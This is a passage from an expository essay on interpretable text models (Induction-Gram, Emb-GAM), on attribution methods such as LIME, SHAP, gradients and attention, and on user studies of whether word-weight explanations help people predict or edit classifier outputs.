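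The search first looks for exact matches, as a transformer's induction head does. It also looks for approximate matches, using a small neural network that measures how similar two passages are. Suppose a text contains "she poured the tea" and "he opened the door", and ends with "they served the". If the network rates the similarity to "served the" as 0.8 for "poured the" and 0.2 for "opened the", a simple weighted vote gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "door" a probability of 0.2.

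A reader can see every passage that contributed to a prediction and how much weight it had. This is a faithful explanation of the model's prediction, which OLMoTrace can't provide for a transformer. The similarity score comes from a network, so the reader can judge whether it is sensible but can't see why "served" is closer to "poured" than to "opened". Induction-Gram improved next-token accuracy by up to about 25 percentage points over earlier readable models. It still trailed Llama 2 7B, a neural model from 2023, and the gap to current models must be larger.

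### Word weights from neural embeddings

Linear text models have a similar problem with rare phrases. To treat "not bad" as praise, a classifier needs a separate weight for that phrase, and most phrases are too rare for it to learn their weights from the training data. In a set of 8,530 sentences from film reviews, 93% of the three-word sequences occur only once.

*Emb-GAM* (Singh and Gao, 2022) uses a neural network to calculate a coefficient for each word or phrase. It passes each word or phrase x through BERT on its own to get an embedding φ(x), and trains a single list of weights w for all of them. The coefficient of x is w · φ(x), and the score of a text is a constant plus the coefficients of its words and phrases.

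Suppose w is (1, 2), and the embeddings are (0.3, −0.4) for "not", (−1, −0.5) for "bad" and (1, 1) for "not bad". The coefficients are −0.5, −2 and 3, which together add 0.5 to the score. A linear model that used only the two single-word coefficients would subtract 2.5. If "not bad" never occurred in the training texts, a classifier with ordinary phrase weights would usually give it a weight of zero, but Emb-GAM can still calculate a coefficient from its embedding.

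After training, a program can store the coefficients in a table and discard BERT, unless it needs coefficients for new phrases. The table is as readable as the restaurant classifier's weights, and someone who disagrees with a coefficient can change it. In a model of film reviews, "not very" had a strongly negative coefficient and "without resorting" a strongly positive one. The table doesn't show how BERT produced the embeddings used to compute these coefficients. In an ordinary linear model, one can at least look for the reason for a phrase's coefficient in the training texts that contain the phrase.

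The accuracy depends heavily on which BERT supplies the embeddings:

| Task | Ordinary phrase weights | Emb-GAM, BERT already trained on the task | Emb-GAM, original BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 67.1% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

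With the original BERT, Emb-GAM was better than ordinary phrase weights on only one task and much worse on another. Most of its advantage therefore comes from using a network already trained on labelled examples of the task. Singh and Gao think accuracy on the tweets improved little because classifying them depends on few combinations of words. On such tasks, Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy seems to hold for text too.

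Emb-GAM also loses some accuracy because it processes each phrase separately and then adds up the results. BERT itself, which reads the whole sentence, scored 93.5% on SST2's separate test set when Google released it in 2018, six or seven points above Emb-GAM. Current models are far more capable than BERT, but SST2 is so easy that they have less room to improve on it than on predicting the next word.

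*The COUNT* (2026) combines the two in the opposite direction, by giving a transformer a table of counts. For each recent phrase, the table lists the most frequent next tokens with their scores. The program averages their embeddings, weighted by score, and adds the result to the transformer's input. If "tea" and "coffee" are the usual words after "a cup of", the vector at "of" starts out closer to the embeddings of both words. The table stays fixed while the transformer trains, so anyone can read an entry or trace it to its source. But every layer then works on the sum, so finding out how an entry affected the prediction takes the same experiments as for any other transformer.

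## Studies of explanations and the people who read them

A table of word weights, such as Emb-GAM's, helps only if people can use it. Designers usually show the weights by highlighting the words that mattered most for a single answer. They can do the same for a neural classifier, so experimenters can test which kind of model produces more useful explanations.

### Scoring the words of one sentence

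A linear classifier that detects complaints might give "bad" a weight of 1.5, "not" a weight of 0.5 and every other word a weight of zero, then add a constant of −1. It would score the sentence "the food was not bad" at 1.0 and wrongly label it a complaint, and the weights would show exactly why.

The other program is the tiny network from the discussion of complexity, which responds to "not" or "bad" but not to both. It gives this sentence a score of −0.5. Removing one of the two words raises the score to 0.5, and removing both returns it to −0.5. None of the network's parameters is the weight of "bad" in this sentence, so a separate method has to calculate that weight.

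**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, deletes words at random, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a linear model to the results. Variants closer to the original count for more. If each deletion halves a variant's importance, the best fit for the network is

score ≈ 0.39 − 0.33 × not − 0.33 × bad.

Both words appear to count against a complaint. But for "the food was bad", LIME would give "bad" a weight of +1, so LIME's weights apply only near one text. They can be inaccurate even there. With both words deleted, the formula gives 0.39, while the network gives −0.5.

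**Gradients** measure how the score responds to a very small change in the input. When both words are present, raising the value of "bad" by 0.01 adds 0.01 through the first neuron and subtracts 0.02 through the second, so the gradient is −1. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from an empty text to the full sentence. In the first half of the path only the first neuron is active and the gradient is +1. In the second half it is −1, so the average is 0. (Real networks receive embeddings, so the program has to combine the gradients of many entries into one number per word.)

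SHAP averages a word's effect over the possible combinations of other words. For example, if adding "bad" raises the score by 1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, its average effect is 0.

"Bad" therefore gets −0.33, −1 or 0 in the same sentence and network, depending on the method. All three numbers are correct, but each measures something different. For the linear classifier, all these methods would give "bad" its weight of 1.5, as long as they had access to the score. This is an advantage of linear models, since nobody has to choose between several explanations of one answer.

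Attention weights require no separate explanation method because the model computes them itself. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the answer.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the view that attention weights are a built-in explanation. They tested whether attention agrees with gradients and whether only one set of attention weights leads to a given prediction. They could find other attention weights for a trained model that produced the same predictions, according to *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022).

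For example, suppose a classifier's answer depends on a weighted average of one number per word, with 1 for "food", 3 for "bad" and 2 for "not". Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. A reader would conclude from the first set of weights that "not" played no part, and from the second that only "not" did.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, proposing other experiments for deciding when attention can serve as an explanation. They concluded that the earlier work hadn't disproved its usefulness, and argued that the answer depends on whether one wants an explanation to be plausible or faithful.

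The reply is persuasive because a trained network calculates its attention weights from the text, whereas the experimenters supplied the alternative weights, which the network might never produce. The alternatives show that one can't infer the weights from the answer, but the network still used its actual weights to calculate that answer.

Attention weights are a small part of a transformer's computation. By the later layers, the vector at "bad" may already contain information from "not", so a high weight on that position needn't mean that the word "bad" mattered. Yan and colleagues describe work by Danish Pruthi and others, who trained models to have misleading attention weights. Attention is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as an explanation, and researchers can test those hypotheses by intervening on the model, as they did with induction heads.

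### Do different models rely on the same words?

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared the words that were important to several classifiers' predictions on three tasks, which used Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and genuine and fake hotel reviews. The models included a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word one weight, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The neural models were BERT and an LSTM with attention. On Yelp, accuracy ranged from 88.8% for XGBoost to 95.5% for BERT, with the SVM at 92.3%.

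They print the ten most important words in one favourable review of a burrito restaurant. The built-in method uses the SVM's weights, XGBoost's own importance scores, or the neural models' attention. The number of words each model shares with the SVM is:

| Model | Built-in method | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| BERT | 1 | 3 |

The explanation method matters as much as the model. BERT's two lists share only the word "enough". The SVM's two lists share only five words, although LIME should recover a linear model's weights. One likely reason is that this SVM outputs only yes or no, so the researchers had to give LIME the values 0.999 and 0.001 in place of real probabilities.

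Across the three tasks, the SVM and XGBoost shared more important words with each other than with the neural models. Important words also varied more from text to text for the LSTM and BERT. Someone who reads many explanations of the SVM will therefore see the same words more often, which should make that model easier to learn. LIME made the models look more alike than their built-in scores did, probably because it uses only their outputs. Surprisingly, two models didn't always share more important words when they gave the same answer than when they disagreed.

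*Key Phrase Classification in Complex Assignments* (Ravikiran, 2020), a study of student assignments, seems to suggest the opposite. Ravikiran sorted phrases from reports into tasks, findings, reasons and intuitions. According to LIME, a classifier built on BERT's vectors and an ordinary SVM relied on the same words about 80% of the time (0.82 and 0.81 for two versions of the SVM), though the words contributed differently.

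The measure is very rough because it counts shared words without comparing their weights, and there is no figure for the overlap expected by chance. In a phrase of twelve words, any two lists of ten must share at least eight. The dataset was also small. *Finding Black Cat in a Coal Cellar* (Ravikiran, 2020), a follow-up, reports that all 791 phrases came from four reports. Both systems ended in an SVM, and BERT itself was not trained on the task. Ravikiran judged the SVM more reliable because it usually focused on words that a person would choose, but called the interpretability results inconclusive. Agreement with a person's choice of words tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

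### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Comparing lists of words can't show whether people understand them. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether people understand the lists that topic models produce. People usually read a topic's most probable words and then give the topic a name. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

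Mayhew (2013) describes the main test in *Reading Tea Leaves*, a set of slides about the study. The experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic, adds a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffles them. A participant might see "milk", "cup", "senator", "tea", "sugar" and "coffee". If the topic has a clear meaning, most people will pick out "senator" as the word that doesn't belong. If the five words have little in common, people can only guess. In a second test, people try to find a topic that doesn't belong to a document.

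Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, including latent Dirichlet allocation, and found that models that were better at predicting unseen documents could have less meaningful topics. A similar conflict had arisen in latent semantic analysis.

### Seeing the weights of a linear model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the simplest case, a linear model with very few weights. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The task involves no text, but the experiments show what people do with weights they can read.

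The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. Every group with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between these groups came from how the experimenters presented the model. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

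People who saw the model's two weights were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw eight weights were worst, behind even people who saw none. Most people could not use eight weights, even though the weights explained the model exactly.

Seeing the weights also didn't make people follow the model more closely when it was right, although they would have done better on average by copying it. Seeing them did make people worse at noticing one of the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

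A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who were shown the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the last, the experimenters pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

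In these results, being able to calculate a model's answer, which Lipton calls simulatability, didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, although people often expect the two abilities to go together.

### Predicting a neural model's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict the outputs of neural classifiers. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier, a type of LSTM, classified sentences from film reviews. Another, a small neural network, predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

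In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw explanations of the 16 answers and made the predictions again. In the other, participants saw the model's answer to a text or record and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The experimenters included as many wrong model answers as right ones, so that nobody could succeed just by judging the reviews themselves.

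The study compared LIME with three other methods. Anchor looks for a few words sufficient to keep the answer the same, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that reverse the answer. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by its most similar training example. Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table shows the change in percentage points, with both tests combined.

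| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant. The margins of error were around 10 points, so useful gains on text are still possible, but there is no sign of large ones.

Word weights help only in some cases, and one example suggests why they can help. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as favourable, and LIME gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment". An edited version kept both words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". Five of the six participants who saw LIME or the prototype explanation correctly predicted that the model's answer would stay the same, compared with three before they saw it.

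The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". LIME gave all five of its words weights below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91, so a reader would expect no edit to matter much. But changing three of those words reversed the answer. Only seven of 13 responses, across all the methods, predicted the reversal.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A designer who only asks users whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it works.

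### Linear and BERT explanations of fake reviews

Two studies used hotel reviews to compare a linear model with BERT. Half the reviews were genuine, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels made up the rest. People are only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds apart, so they can't rely on what they already know.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether explanations help people do the task itself. Their linear SVM was right 86.3% of the time and their BERT model 90.9%. In each of three experiments, 480 people on Mechanical Turk judged 20 reviews apiece.

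In the first experiment, short tutorials based on the SVM raised people's accuracy to only about 60%. In the second, everyone had a tutorial, and most also saw the SVM's ten most important words highlighted in each review. When the colours showed whether each word pointed to a fake or a genuine review, accuracy rose to about 70%. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference.

The third experiment compared three sources of highlights: the SVM's weights, LIME applied to BERT, and BERT's attention. People did best with the SVM's highlights, even though the SVM was less accurate than BERT, and worst with those from attention. This order held with or without a tutorial, and all the differences were significant.

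The result for attention may partly reflect the use of colour, because attention weights don't show which label a word supports, so their highlights could have only one colour. The comparison between the SVM and LIME is fairer, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of model, because the SVM's weights are exact and stay the same from review to review, while LIME approximates BERT separately for each one. People may have had more trouble with the approximation than with the actual basis for BERT's predictions.

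The SVM's explanations also puzzled people. It treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, apparently because people who imagine a stay mention the city rather than particular places. In interviews before the main experiments, all 12 students who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why some words counted as deceptive. They could see the exact association but had to invent a reason for it, a limitation of linear models that Lipton pointed out in 2017.

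In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to guess whether a model, either logistic regression or BERT, would call a review fake, and then to edit the review to make the model less confident. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but couldn't alter the experience the review described. They saw the model's confidence change as they edited. They had explanations for 20 practice reviews but not for the ten test reviews.

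For some participants, the researchers explained BERT using a linear model trained to reproduce its answers on 13,700 other reviews. The linear model matched BERT 88.2% of the time, and the researchers highlighted words according to its weights. One group also saw the 20 strongest words for each answer. In the table, the results for guesses cover all the reviews, while the results for edits cover only the test reviews.

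| Model | Explanation | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence (points) | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
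| BERT | Linear imitation and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. This is most striking for logistic regression, because its explanation was completely faithful and people still guessed little better than chance. A review contains many words with small weights, and readers don't add them up. The weights helped a little with editing, though the three-point improvement is at the edge of statistical significance.

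The word list made the clearest difference, letting people reverse almost a third of BERT's answers, more than twice as many as people without an explanation. Rudin objected that an imitation of a model must be wrong somewhere, and the word list gave a different answer from BERT in about one review in eight. It was still far more useful for editing than LIME or integrated gradients, perhaps because its weights stayed the same across reviews, so people could remember them.

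The study shows that a simple description learned from a neural model's behaviour can help people more than a detailed account of single answers. It can't show whether a linear model is easier to manipulate than BERT when the explanations are equally good, because the logistic regression group had no such list.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of these experiments used classifiers with two possible answers. A chatbot chooses hundreds of tokens in one reply, and each choice could have its own set of word weights. A 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt would then have about 625,000 weights. Highlights showing all of them would be nearly unreadable, so results about highlights provide little evidence about explanations that summarise a whole reply.

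Explanations may be easier to understand when they are built from whole sentences. Yan and colleagues built a neural classifier that assigns each sentence of a review a topic and a sentiment, then shows how these combine into a verdict. They report that people understood its explanations better than those of other interpretable neural classifiers. But this classifier was designed to be explained, and people usually want to understand a chatbot that already exists.

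The participants were also mostly unfamiliar with the models and had at most an hour or two to learn about them. An engineer who works with one model for months may learn much more from its weights, and a researcher can run experiments on a neural network that the participants couldn't. The studies by Hase and Bansal and by Arora and colleagues therefore show only that these explanations weren't enough for these readers, not that the models are impossible to understand.

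People can like an explanation without learning from it, and this could matter more when a chatbot explains itself in fluent sentences. In the first experiment on fake reviews, as many as 90% of the people given one of the tutorials called it useful, but accuracy stayed near 60% after every tutorial. The written reasoning of current models is much more persuasive than a few coloured words, so users' satisfaction with it would be weak evidence that they can predict the model.

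Some recent tests don't involve people. Tigges and colleagues, for example, had a language model check their descriptions of neurons. Researchers can test far more descriptions this way than people could read, but a language model's success doesn't show that people would understand the network from the same descriptions.
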